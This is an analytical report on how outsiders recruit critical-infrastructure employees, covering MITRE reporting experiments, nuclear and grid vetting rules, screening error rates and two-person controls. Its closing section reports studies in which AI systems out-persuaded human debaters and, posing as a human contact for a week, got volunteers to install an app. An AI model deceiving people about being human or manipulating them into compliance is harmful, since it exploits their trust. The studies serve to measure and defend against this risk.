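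CPNI's paper on IT misuse is evidence that outsiders recruit infrastructure employees. Where employees had installed malware from USB sticks, it was mostly because attackers had cultivated them or had found phishing too difficult. The paper also mentions criminal and terrorist groups that coerced employees into looking up people or facilities. CPNI gives no totals for these cases, so they don't show how often recruitment happens.

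### How detection and prosecution change the shares

A collection of convicted insiders would accurately show what share had been recruited only if recruited insiders and those who acted on their own were equally likely to be caught and convicted. In 2005, Schneier raised a related problem with a study in which most insiders who attacked their employers had been caught. He pointed out that the study included only attacks that somebody had noticed, and that a disrupted network is far easier to notice than a theft.

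If recruited insiders are half as likely as other insiders to end up in CERT's collection, their true share is about 25%, not the 14% CERT found. If they are twice as likely, it is about 7.5%.

A professional recruiter can teach an employee to hide what he does and avoid using him too often. An employee who gets caught may keep quiet about the recruiter, in which case the record shows someone who acted alone.

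On the other hand, a recruited insider has at least one accomplice, who may be careless, boast or cooperate with the police. In a scheme with several bribed employees, like Fahd's at AT&T, one arrest can expose everyone else.

The PERSEREC collection could also contain too many volunteers. Undercover agents or their informants were in contact with 28 of the 83 people at some point. Someone who writes to a foreign embassy to offer secrets may attract investigators, who can then pose as the buyer. Investigators have fewer chances to do that when a foreign service discreetly approaches an employee. The collection also omits everyone who refused an undercover agent's offer and so committed no crime, although those refusals would be very useful for estimating an acceptance rate.

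Insiders' share of security incidents can depend on which incidents are counted. Dark Reading describes a 2013 report in which insiders accounted for 69% of more than 47,000 incidents, but outsiders accounted for 92% of the 621 with a confirmed loss of data. Many of the insider incidents were presumably mistakes or minor rule-breaking. A security company could honestly quote either figure, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge how much employees contribute to serious breaches.

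### The 2013 estimate for American infrastructure

The Department of Homeland Security's 2013 National Risk Estimate relied on experts' judgement instead of counts of cases. The department put the experts' ratings of likelihood and harm through a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random numbers from the ranges the experts gave to produce an average and a spread. This is a reasonable way to show how much the experts' uncertainty matters, but it would not correct a mistake they all shared, such as imagining recruitment to be much easier than it is.

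The Department of Homeland Security warned that companies without good data for their sector would probably underestimate the threat and spend too little on security or spend money on the wrong things. They might as easily overestimate the threat, since an electricity company that read only the Hitachi ID press release could conclude that criminals had approached half its staff.

The estimate does include a useful future scenario in which companies have layered their defences so well that a single insider can do little alone and may have to collude with others. A recruiter would then need two or more employees to agree. If each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing, both members of a given pair would agree only 0.25% of the time. However, colleagues who trust each other do not decide independently, and at AT&T one bribed employee could help to find the next.

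## Experiments on whether people report or accept an approach

The reporting rate of at most 39% in MITRE's 2020 LinkedIn experiment is good evidence that many approaches go unreported, but much weaker evidence of how many employees would accept one.

### MITRE's false recruiter on LinkedIn

The 300 employees worked for a medium-sized company in the Washington area. MITRE's psychologists, who had ethical approval to use fictitious recruiters, based their three messages on ones that foreign adversaries had sent. An employee could easily have mistaken the first message for an ordinary job enquiry, but this was less likely by the third. Choosing employees at random avoided relying on volunteers, who might have been unusually interested in security.

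The psychologists then invited people who had reported the messages and people who had not to a one-hour interview, with open-ended questions and a 109-item questionnaire about their attitudes, intentions, perceptions, emotions and decisions. Anyone tempted by the recruiter had good reason to hide it in a security interview, so the method was better suited to finding out whether employees disliked the reporting system than whether they had considered helping the recruiter.

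Most of the 300 employees did not report the messages. If 39% did, that is 117 people. Other accounts give the rate as 35%, or 105 people. They include *Elicitation* (2025), a bulletin from a US defence agency's Behavioral Threat Analysis Center (BTAC), and *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024). Both cite the same 2020 experiment, so they don't confirm the rate independently. The two figures are compatible because "no more than 39%" is an upper limit, and the higher one may include some doubtful reports.

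MITRE found statistical differences between the two groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but did not specify the differences in its public summary. The psychologists also examined the usual explanations for low reporting: employees dislike the reporting system, doubt they will stay anonymous, fear retaliation or expect a poor response from security staff. MITRE did not state in the summary which explanations the evidence supported, only that the team made recommendations for security training, reporting systems and insider threat programmes.

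According to MITRE's *Media & Publications*, the insider threat team keeps most of its research private because its sponsors' work is sensitive and publishing could help adversaries. This policy is reasonable and explains the lack of detail, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the 183 who didn't report mostly feared retaliation or mostly just rarely opened LinkedIn. If 100 of the 300 never saw the messages, for example, 117 reports would be 59% of those who did.

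### Training by practice

In a later experiment, Caputo and colleagues tested whether training could raise the reporting rate. They studied "malicious elicitation", drawing out sensitive information through what looks like ordinary professional contact. The participants were 72 MITRE employees who had volunteered for a study of training in safe networking and signed a consent form.

All 72 participants read slides about security and the warning signs of a suspicious request. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half that the study was over. The other half practised for about five weeks, receiving four suspicious emails, four harmless ones and, if they had given a mobile number, a suspicious text message. Each week they learned which messages they should have reported. Then the researchers told them, too, that the study was over.

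The test began two weeks after each group's training ended. Over the next 12 months, the researchers sent 12 suspicious messages and five harmless ones, such as an invitation to join a network for scientists. A security filter accidentally blocked one of the suspicious messages to the practice group. The participants had agreed to take part in a study but did not know they were still in it, which mattered because people who expect a test are more alert. The practice group reported 69% of the suspicious messages during the five weeks of practice and 55% in the following year, although the messages also differed between the two periods.

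| Average share of messages | Slides only | Slides and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious messages reported | 31.0% | 54.7% |
| Suspicious messages answered | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Harmless messages reported | 8.5% | 18.2% |

Practice raised the reporting rate by about 24 percentage points, and Caputo and colleagues saw no clear sign that the effect faded during the year. They recommend repeating the practice annually and automating the feedback, which a team member had to send by hand. But each group had only 36 people, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference could be due to the extra time the practice group spent thinking about suspicious messages rather than the practice itself.

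Practice also produced more false alarms. Suppose an employee receives one suspicious message and 50 harmless invitations in a year. At the reporting rates in the experiment, security staff would get about 17 false alarms for every real report from the practice group, and about 14 from the slides-only group. The practice group would send roughly twice as many reports, and a slightly smaller share of them would be real. The researchers consider a false alarm the least harmful mistake an employee can make, which is true as long as someone has time to check the reports.

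Unlike the LinkedIn study, this one has published results on who reports. People who had reported more messages in the eight months before the study tended to report more during it. Gender and security clearance made no substantial difference. Employees who had been at MITRE longer reported less, by roughly eight percentage points for every ten years. An employer that trains only new staff would therefore miss longer-serving employees, who most need a reminder and may also have wider access.

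### Why silence is not acceptance

Caputo and colleagues use the psychologists Latané and Darley's model of when bystanders step in. An employee has to notice the message, recognise it as a risk, accept that reporting it is his job, work out how to report it and then do so. He can fail at any of these steps without having decided to help the recruiter. Someone who never opens LinkedIn won't notice the message, and someone who is flattered by a job offer may not recognise the risk. Others assume that a colleague will report it, can't find the right form or forget.

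Whether employees answer a suspicious message is better evidence of willingness than whether they report it. In the slides-only group, employees reported 31.0% of the suspicious messages and answered 3.9%, so they did neither with at least 65%. Employees can't agree to a deal without contacting the recruiter, so if nobody replied by another route, at most 3.9% of these messages could have led to one. The share that would have is probably lower, because some of the replies may have been refusals or questions about who was writing.

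That limit is per message. With 12 messages a year, an answer rate of 3.9% means about one reply a year for every two employees. A few talkative people may have sent most of the replies, but the share of employees who answered at least once was probably well above 3.9%. The messages also asked for information without offering large bribes. More people might answer an offer of $500,000, if only out of curiosity.

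A real recruitment campaign aimed at MITRE employees produced even fewer reports. Massey (2023), a director at MITRE, describes how 57 employees received the same email over 15 days in March 2022. The sender claimed to represent a consulting company, but MITRE concluded that the email came from a foreign talent programme, through which a government recruits experts working abroad. Fifty of the 57 held a Secret or Top Secret clearance, and at least 27 were experts in artificial intelligence or quantum technology.

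Only three of them, or 5%, reported the email. They said the message and its sender were clearly suspicious. Others told MITRE that they had deleted the email, ignored it or never seen it. These explanations are plausible for a mass email, but an employee who had replied would also have had reason to say he had ignored it. Massey does not mention anyone who accepted.

The gap between 5% and the rates in the experiments probably has several causes. Caputo and colleagues chose suspicious messages that a separate group of employees had rated as showing clear warning signs, and sent them to volunteers who had recently read about those signs. A real recruiter tries to avoid such signs, so the 39% in the LinkedIn study may be too high for a well-disguised approach. It could be too low for a blunt request to plant malware, which nobody could mistake for networking.

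After MITRE publicised the incident to its staff, reports of suspicious emails rose by 39%. This is an increase, not a reporting rate, and it matches the LinkedIn result only by coincidence. If reports of recruitment emails had risen in the same proportion, the reporting rate would have gone from 5% to about 7%. Still, MITRE found out that 57 people had received the email, presumably because the three reports gave its security staff a sender to search for. A low reporting rate can therefore be enough to expose a recruiter who sends the same email to many people.

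### What reporting costs the employee

Employees may also keep quiet because they expect a report to hurt them. *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting* (Davison, 2024), a notice for water utilities, summarises a Carleton University study of how employees report their colleagues. The employees wanted to report worrying behaviour, "but not at their own expense". Caputo and colleagues also cite 2003 research by Wood and Marshall-Mies, which found that people working with classified information underreported suspicious colleagues even though reporting was compulsory.

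Reporting a stranger should be easier, since no colleague gets into trouble. But the employee may worry about drawing suspicion to himself, as Chris Ward did when he called the police after the Northern Bank robbery. This worry grows if he chatted with the recruiter for a week before realising what the man wanted, because he would have to admit to the conversation to report it. He might prefer to delete it.

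The Carleton researchers recommend that employers set clear rules and apply them consistently, keep training staff, and offer incentives to people who report. *Predictors of employees' cyber incident reporting intention* (2026) adds that psychological safety, the confidence that speaking up won't bring punishment, may encourage reporting. That study used written scenarios and measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would actually do. Some of the MITRE employees who ignored the 2022 email would presumably have said beforehand that they would report one like it.

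### What it would take to measure acceptance

MITRE's LinkedIn study counted reports, and its training study counted reports and replies. Neither experiment measured what share of people accepted an approach.

Real offers would create an ethical problem even if the researchers stopped before anyone acted. Once an employee agrees, the researchers know something that could end his career, and his employer will want his name. The researchers could promise beforehand to keep the names secret, but an electricity company might not allow a study that leaves it with an unidentified operator who has agreed to open a breaker.

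A laboratory game avoids most of these problems. One player can offer another money for a decision that harms a third player. Researchers can vary the size of the bribe, the harm to the third player or the chance that the bribed player loses everything. They can also let the briber do the other player a favour first, as Kriuchkov did when he paid for the weekend at Lake Tahoe. If they assign players to these conditions at random, they can learn which conditions change behaviour and in which direction.

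The share of players who take the bribe in a game would be a poor estimate of the share of control-room operators who would take one. A student who gets caught loses an afternoon's winnings, and the victim loses a few dollars. An operator risks prison and might cut off his own street's water, so he has much stronger reasons to refuse. But a recruiter can also offer him several years' pay, which few research budgets could match, so it is hard to know whether a game would overstate or understate how many operators would accept.

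Office employees are a better comparison because they have real jobs to lose. MITRE's results probably apply best to staff like those it tested, who deal with strangers by email every day and have had security training. An operator asked to stop a pump would recognise the danger more easily than an analyst asked a vague question about his research. But the operator may be less used to reporting messages, particularly one that a friend sends to his private phone during a night shift.

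MITRE says its method is ready for other organisations to use, including those that run critical infrastructure. A power company could send the same kind of messages to its own operators and count the reports, and researchers could compare human recruiters with AI ones in the same way. But control rooms are small. With 20 operators and a true reporting rate of 39%, chance alone could easily produce a measured rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

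Acceptance would be even harder to measure because it is probably much rarer. If 1% of operators would accept an offer, a test of 20 operators would have an 82% chance of finding none who did. Researchers would need to approach about 300, the number of people MITRE contacted on LinkedIn, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

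## Vetting rules for nuclear, power and chemical workers

Regulators base their vetting rules on the harm an employee could do, because nobody has measured how many operators would accept a recruiter's offer. The strictest American rules therefore cover places where that harm could involve radiation or a nuclear weapon.

One federal regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, defines the most sensitive jobs at certain nuclear sites as those whose holder could steal nuclear material or commit dangerous sabotage, whether alone, with someone who has no clearance, or by directing or coercing others. A job can therefore count as sensitive because its holder could help an outsider, even if the holder could do little alone.

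### Getting into a nuclear power plant

Workers who enter the protected area of an American nuclear power plant without an escort must first pass the checks in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. The same checks apply to people whose jobs let them affect the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness electronically, even if they never visit it. Contractors' staff are covered too. A plant may rely on a contractor's own vetting, but only the plant can grant access.

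The plant verifies the applicant's identity, reviews his credit history and criminal record, and asks about his work over the past three years. It also speaks to references, who can't be close relatives or people he lives with. The applicant takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist then interviews anyone whose scores raise concern, and everyone applying for a critical job.

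Nuclear plants repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For workers in critical jobs, including reactor operators, armed guards and plant network administrators, they repeat these checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five. Supervisors review each worker every year. Every 31 days, managers must re-approve the list of people who may enter each vital area, where the most safety-critical equipment is.

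Someone refused access at one plant can't enter any other, even with an escort, until they pass the full initial vetting process. A worker who is offered a bribe therefore has a lot to lose.

A separate set of rules, Part 26, covers fitness for duty, which includes drugs, alcohol and fatigue. Each year, plants must carry out at least half as many random drug and alcohol tests as they have workers. The tests are mainly for safety, but a worker with an expensive addiction may also be easier to bribe or blackmail.

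### The changes proposed in 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which writes these rules, tightened access controls after the attacks of September 2001. It now wants to relax some of them. Its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, published on 26 June 2026, responds to a presidential order to cut unnecessary burdens on the industry.

| | Rule in force in July 2026 | Proposed rule |
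|---|---|---|
| Credit history | Checked at hiring and every 3 or 5 years | Checked at hiring only |
| Supervisor's yearly review | Everyone | Only workers whose supervisor rarely sees them |
| Random drug and alcohol tests | 50% a year | 25% for most of a plant's own employees |
| Audits of a plant's vetting programme | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Audits of contractors' vetting services | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
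| Full vetting at a new plant | Before fuel arrives | Before fuel goes into the reactor |

The NRC argues that credit rechecks add little, and that criminal record updates and observant colleagues reveal problems better. Its explanation of this change cites operating experience but gives no figures. The PERSEREC study of people who stole from the US military gives the argument some support, since few of them showed signs of debt. A credit report would also be a poor way to catch a worker who had already taken a bribe, because he would look more reliable if he used the money to pay off his loans.

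The proposed cut in random testing would not apply to reactor operators, security staff or the supervisors who direct critical work. For the plant's other employees, it would lower the chance of being tested at least once in a year from about 39% to about 22%, assuming the plant draws names independently each time. The NRC bases its case on about 35 years of results, in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as plants' own employees. Those results are a good reason to concentrate drug tests on contractors, but they are weak evidence about bribery, because an employee who doesn't use drugs may still take bribes.

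Some of the changes could improve vetting. Plants that joined the FBI's Rap Back service would learn of a worker's arrest soon after it happened, and in return could repeat the full criminal check less often. All plants could also collect saliva samples under observation instead of testing urine. Between 25% and 30% of the drug-testing violations recorded each year are attempts to cheat, usually by submitting a substitute sample.

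The proposal to delay full vetting at new plants is harder to judge. The NRC reasons that fresh fuel is no more dangerous in a plant's storeroom than it was on the road, and that the risk starts to grow when workers load it into the reactor. This is right about radiation, but Wilkinson's mines did enormous damage at Koeberg without releasing any, when the fuel was on site and the plant had not yet started up. The present American rule would require a plant at that stage to fully vet someone like him, while the proposed rule would let it keep relying on the simpler screening used during construction.

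Some plants could also drop psychological assessments and full training in observing colleagues if they showed that no attack could cause a dangerous release, even if nobody intervened. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* already contains this lighter programme for some newer designs. The programme makes sense as protection against radiation, but it does less for people who depend on the plant's electricity, since a bribed operator could still shut the plant down.

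*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), a statement by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that the proposal as a whole would let owners "dramatically weaken" their defences to save money. The NRC expects the proposal to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. That sum covers everything in the proposal, including changes to guards' training and the storage of spent fuel, so it doesn't show how much plants would save on vetting.

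The president's order gave the NRC 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish its new rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports that the NRC published its final rule on licensing hearings on 3 November. The security rule was apparently still a proposal then.

### Nuclear weapons, the grid and chemical sites

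People who handle or guard nuclear weapons material for the US Department of Energy belong to its Human Reliability Program, which is stricter than the rules for power plants. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program works at Y-12, a weapons site in Tennessee. Applicants have an interview, a mental status examination, cognitive tests and a questionnaire about psychological problems. Staff then have a psychological examination every year. The Department of Defense runs a similar programme for people who work with the weapons themselves, and its assessors can see these workers' medical, mental health, police and employment records.

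The electricity grid has much lighter rules, set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in a standard called CIP-004. The version that took effect in 2024 requires utilities to confirm workers' identities and check seven years of their criminal history before giving them access to important control systems, and to repeat the check at least every seven years. Utilities don't have to test workers psychologically or look at their credit. When a worker leaves, the utility has 24 hours to end their physical and remote access.

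Until July 2023, the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk chemical sites to check the identity, criminal history and right to work of people with access to sensitive areas, and to look for ties to terrorism. Congress then let the programme's legal authority lapse. Companies could still check criminal records themselves, but the government no longer compared their workers' names with its terrorist watchlist. That comparison might have stopped an infiltrator with terrorist ties, but it would not have identified a worker without such ties who accepted a criminal's money.

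| Work | Who needs checking | Main checks | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Anyone with unescorted or significant electronic access | Identity, past jobs, credit, criminal record, psychological test | Every 3 or 5 years, depending on the check and the job |
| Nuclear weapons work (Department of Energy) | People who handle or guard weapons material | Security clearance, medical and psychological evaluation, drug tests | Every year |
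| Bulk power grid | People with access to the more important control systems | Identity and criminal record | At least every 7 years |
| High-risk chemical sites | People with access to sensitive areas | Identity, criminal record, right to work, terrorist ties | Federal authority lapsed in 2023 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes non-binding guidance for governments on insider threats. It recommends checking people's trustworthiness before and during employment, and limiting what any one person can access or do in case the checks fail.

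In Belgium, the government screens port workers and issues any negative assessment. At an American nuclear plant, a company official decides whether a worker is trustworthy, although the company also reports names to an FBI screening centre. A government may hold intelligence that an employer would never see, but the employer knows how the person behaves at work, which matters more after hiring.

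### Who falls outside the rules

No comparable federal rule covers water utility operators, so a small town's water company can decide how thoroughly to check its staff, or whether to check them at all. The same is true of phone shops. Carter, who swapped SIM cards in Portland, needed his employer's trust and a login, but not a regulator's approval.

The grid rules also have a gap. NERC sorts control systems by how much harm their failure could do, and doesn't require vetting for the lowest category. This is defensible for any single small substation, because losing it would affect few people, but it is harder to defend if a recruiter can approach staff at many small sites at once.

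The vetting rules formally cover contractors, at least at nuclear plants and the larger grid sites, but operators often leave the checking to someone else. The NRC wants plants to audit contractors' vetting services more often than their own programmes, because plants can't easily observe what contractors do. Its proposal would keep that difference but double the time between audits. All three saboteurs at Maroochy, Koeberg and Camden came in through contractors, so auditing less often may be the wrong way to save money.

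Extending nuclear-style vetting to all other infrastructure employees would be expensive, because a phone company, for example, has thousands of shop staff, many of whom leave within a year or two. Vetting them might not be worth it, depending on how many corruptible people it would find and how many honest ones it would turn away.

### How many honest people a test rejects

Baweja and colleagues studied psychological screening for the Department of Defense, which was considering it for most or all applicants. They reviewed the published research and interviewed nine experts from different organisations. They found solid evidence that some traits, including narcissism, low empathy and a tendency to hold grudges, go with a higher risk of insider attacks, but concluded that screening everyone would be premature.

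One of their reasons is that the traits are common and attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs, and ten of them would accept a bribe if somebody offered one. A test correctly flags 80% of those ten and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It would then flag eight corruptible people and 999 honest ones, so a flagged applicant would have only a 0.8% chance of being corruptible. In general, where *b* is the share of applicants who are corruptible, *s* the share of those whom the test flags, and *f* the share of honest applicants it flags by mistake:

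chance that a flagged person is corruptible = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

These numbers are invented, and 80% is probably generous, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. When very few people are corruptible, most of those who fail the test will be honest unless it almost never fails an honest person.

Giving the flagged applicants a second test, equally accurate and with independent mistakes, would leave about six corruptible people and 100 honest ones flagged. That would raise the chance that a flagged person is corruptible from 0.8% to about 6%. The Federal Aviation Administration screens air traffic controllers in this way, with a questionnaire for everyone and a closer examination for those whose scores cross a threshold. But each round also misses some corruptible people, and after two tests three or four of the ten corruptible applicants would be hired.

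In the security-focused assessment that Baweja and colleagues describe, a clinician spends three to three and a half hours interviewing the applicant and scoring the answers. Giving it to all 1,007 people the first test flagged would take more than 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one clinician's working time.

Between 24% and 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better, according to research that Baweja and colleagues cite. Good questionnaires include questions designed to catch this, but an applicant sent by an intelligence service has more reason than most to prepare. If half of the ten corruptible applicants gave convincing false answers, the first test would catch four of them instead of eight, while still rejecting 999 honest people.

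The evidence for the traits is also limited because it comes mostly from case studies of known attackers, many of whom were angry and acted on their own. An employee who helps an outsider for money, or because a friend asked, may have a quite different personality. Baweja and colleagues also note that there is no accepted profile of an insider attacker, even for the better-studied kinds.

Screening is still useful. In the example, the first test alone reduces the number of corruptible people hired from ten to two. Rejecting about 125 honest applicants for each corruptible one may be justified at a nuclear weapons site, where one mistake could be catastrophic, but it would be absurd at a phone shop. All nine experts recommended that the Department of Defense do more screening than at present, but not screen everyone.

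### Recruitment happens after the check

Even a perfect test would only identify people who were corruptible on the day they took it. If a worker's marriage or finances collapse at a random moment between two checks, the next check comes on average two and a half years later under a five-year rule, and 18 months later under a three-year rule. That leaves a recruiter plenty of time to find the worker first. Kriuchkov made his offer to the Tesla employee 18 days after his first message.

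The next check may not reveal much, because bribery doesn't appear on an employee's criminal record until somebody catches him. Continuous notice of arrests, which the NRC wants to encourage, has the same limit. A criminal record check on Carter the day before agents searched his home would presumably have found nothing about the SIM swaps.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects cases of insiders who betrayed the trust placed in them. Its best-known example is the 1984 murder of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. Two of her bodyguards, both Sikhs, shot her a few months after she sent the army into Sikhism's holiest shrine. An earlier background check could have correctly found them loyal at the time.

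Bunn and Sagan also discuss the Northern Bank robbery, which better vetting of the two coerced employees could not have prevented.

These cases show that vetted people can become insider threats, but not how often this happens. Bunn and Sagan chose them to teach security managers what can go wrong, so they left out the many vetted employees who never caused trouble. We also can't tell how many people vetting kept out or deterred from applying. Few nuclear workers are known to have taken bribes, which may be because the rules work or because hardly anyone has tried to bribe them.

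No one has described a vetting failure in the theft from American Superconductor, but the case shows how a recruiter can get around access limits by choosing a trusted employee. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, the company had sharply limited who could see its turbine software and kept it on a separate server in Europe. Sinovel recruited an employee who already had access.

### Asking colleagues to watch

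Regulators require nuclear plants to run a behavioural observation programme because people change. Everyone with access learns to recognise worrying behaviour, passes an examination on it and takes a refresher about once a year. Workers must report concerns about a colleague, and an official then reconsiders that colleague's access. If the official doubts that the colleague is trustworthy, he must withdraw access while investigating.

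Unlike a background check, observation continues every day, but it depends on nuclear workers who may be reluctant to report a friend because they know he could lose his livelihood. Bunn and Sagan give an example of warning signs that people saw and did not act on. Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax, described his own disturbed state of mind in emails to a colleague. The FBI later concluded that he had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial.

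A bribed employee may give his colleagues less to notice than Ivins did. The Task Force lists warning signs such as odd hours, unexplained foreign trips and an interest in other people's work, but adds that an innocent person can show all of them and that someone who shows none can still be a threat. The employees who unlocked phones for Fahd did so at their desks during normal hours, and it looked like part of their jobs.

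This weakens the NRC's argument for dropping the yearly review of workers whose supervisors see them often. The NRC considers the review redundant, and it probably is for obvious problems such as drunkenness. But a supervisor who sees someone every day may have stopped looking closely. Having to sign an assessment once a year might prompt him to think about the worker, or he might tick the same boxes as last year. Nobody seems to have tested which is more common.

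Nuclear workers must also report certain things about themselves, including arrests, criminal charges and court orders. The paragraph that sets out this duty doesn't mention offers of money from outsiders. Plants can require employees to report such offers in their own procedures, and this would be worthwhile because an employee who knows he must report an approach doesn't have to decide whether it is serious enough to mention.

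### Two people for one act

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to do or witness a sensitive act. Both need to understand the work well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, so a guard who can't tell one valve from another is not much of a check on a saboteur. Each must also be able to stop the act or raise the alarm.

The two-person rule doesn't depend on predicting who is corruptible, so it still works when vetting has missed somebody. It also gives an honest employee under pressure an excuse, because he can truthfully tell the recruiter that he can't act alone. The recruiter then has to approach a second employee, who might report him, or ask the first to recruit one.

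A two-person rule is expensive where one person normally works alone. A week has 168 hours, so keeping a second operator in a control room around the clock takes more than four extra full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A large grid operator can afford that, but it might double the operating staff of a small water company.

A cheaper version applies the two-person rule only to rare and dangerous acts. An operator could still start and stop pumps alone, but would need approval from a second person, who could be at another site, to change alarm settings or give an outsider remote access. This would protect fewer acts, but they would include some of the most useful ones for a saboteur. The software has to enforce the rule, however, and if colleagues share passwords to save time, one of them can approve his own request.

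### Removing access when people leave

The Task Force warns that an insider can do as much damage in the 30 to 90 days after leaving as before. It recommends a departure checklist that includes changing door codes, deleting accounts and reviewing the person's network activity over the previous month. NERC's 24-hour limit makes some of these steps mandatory for larger utilities.

Deleting a former employee's own account is often not enough. Boden needed only a radio and a station computer at Maroochy, and Sherman's fake affiliate accounts outlasted his telecom job. An employer therefore also has to look for equipment that former employees kept and other accounts that they created.

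An employer can't take back what a former employee knows. The Task Force suggests calling former employees a week or two after they leave to ask how they are. The call costs almost nothing, and a saboteur might seek out an angry former operator who knows the plant.

### Does monitoring make people easier to recruit?

Heavy monitoring could breed resentment. Baweja and colleagues report concerns that extra scrutiny damages morale and makes employees feel profiled. It may also discourage people from seeking treatment for mental health problems, for fear that a diagnosis will count against them. If grievance makes people more willing to help an outsider, heavy monitoring could turn some employees into insider threats.

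A little resentment would cancel out the benefit. Suppose ten of a company's 10,000 employees would accept a bribe, and new monitoring stops five of them. If the monitoring also embitters 200 employees, and one in 40 of those becomes willing to take a bribe, those five replace the five it stopped.

The usual reply is that resentment depends on how an employer monitors people. The Task Force advises companies to explain new measures so that staff see them as "being done for them and not to them", and says that employees will cooperate only if they believe the company respects their privacy. The nuclear rules also let workers who lose access learn why, add information and ask for an impartial review by managers who were not involved. But they stay locked out during the review, which is hard on anyone a colleague has reported by mistake.

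This reply is sensible, but it rests more on experience and common sense than on measurement. Baweja and colleagues point out that organisations rarely measure troublesome behaviour before and after they introduce screening, and those that do seldom publish the results. Without such studies, the safest measures are probably those that restrict what a job allows without judging the person who holds it. An operator may resent a yearly psychological examination, but he is less likely to take offence at a rule that every change to the alarm settings, including his manager's, needs a second signature.

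## AI systems as persuaders and paymasters

A rule that requires two signatures hinders an AI recruiter as much as a human one. To get even one signature, an AI would have to persuade an employee, maintain the relationship for as long as that takes, convince him that he will be paid, and then pay him. Researchers have tested how well AI systems persuade people and win their trust. The evidence on payment is thinner and comes mostly from a website where software can hire people for odd jobs.

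### Persuading strangers by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after chatting by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

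The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
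| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The AI systems were apparently more persuasive because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. An operator who gets 300 words back within a second will probably guess that he isn't texting a person, so an AI that has to pass as human would lose much of this advantage. It would then be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and most criminals couldn't hire anyone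 that good.

The fourth experiment is closer to recruitment because donating meant participants giving up their own money. They could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers whose firm had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

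However, the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. An employee either hands over a login or doesn't, so the six-point difference is probably a better guide to bribery than the threefold difference in money.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the donors again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. An employee who agrees to something in a chat must still be willing at his next shift, which may be only a day or two away, and these follow-ups were too late to measure how much persuasion wears off that quickly.

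Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had signed up for paid surveys and had little at stake, and that the AI's advantage over strangers might not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. The last limit matters a great deal here because Kriuchkov was an old acquaintance of the Tesla employee, Fahd's first recruits at AT&T brought in colleagues, and many of the saboteurs in Europe heard about the work from friends. An AI would compete with recruiters like these as well as with strangers on Telegram.

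### A week of friendly messages

An AI might make up for being a stranger to an employee by befriending him. Criminals already do this in romance-baiting scams, befriending people online for weeks or months before steering them into fake investments. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending.

In one study, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (ten people) and the human partners with 18% (four people). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and one described its company as "almost addictive".

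Luck could explain much of the six-person difference, and the comparison wasn't quite even. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app, so some volunteers may just have preferred the AI's app. Real scammers also have far more practice than the human partners, who were university recruits with six hours of training and took part during their ordinary working day. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a bored or suspicious operator can stop answering.

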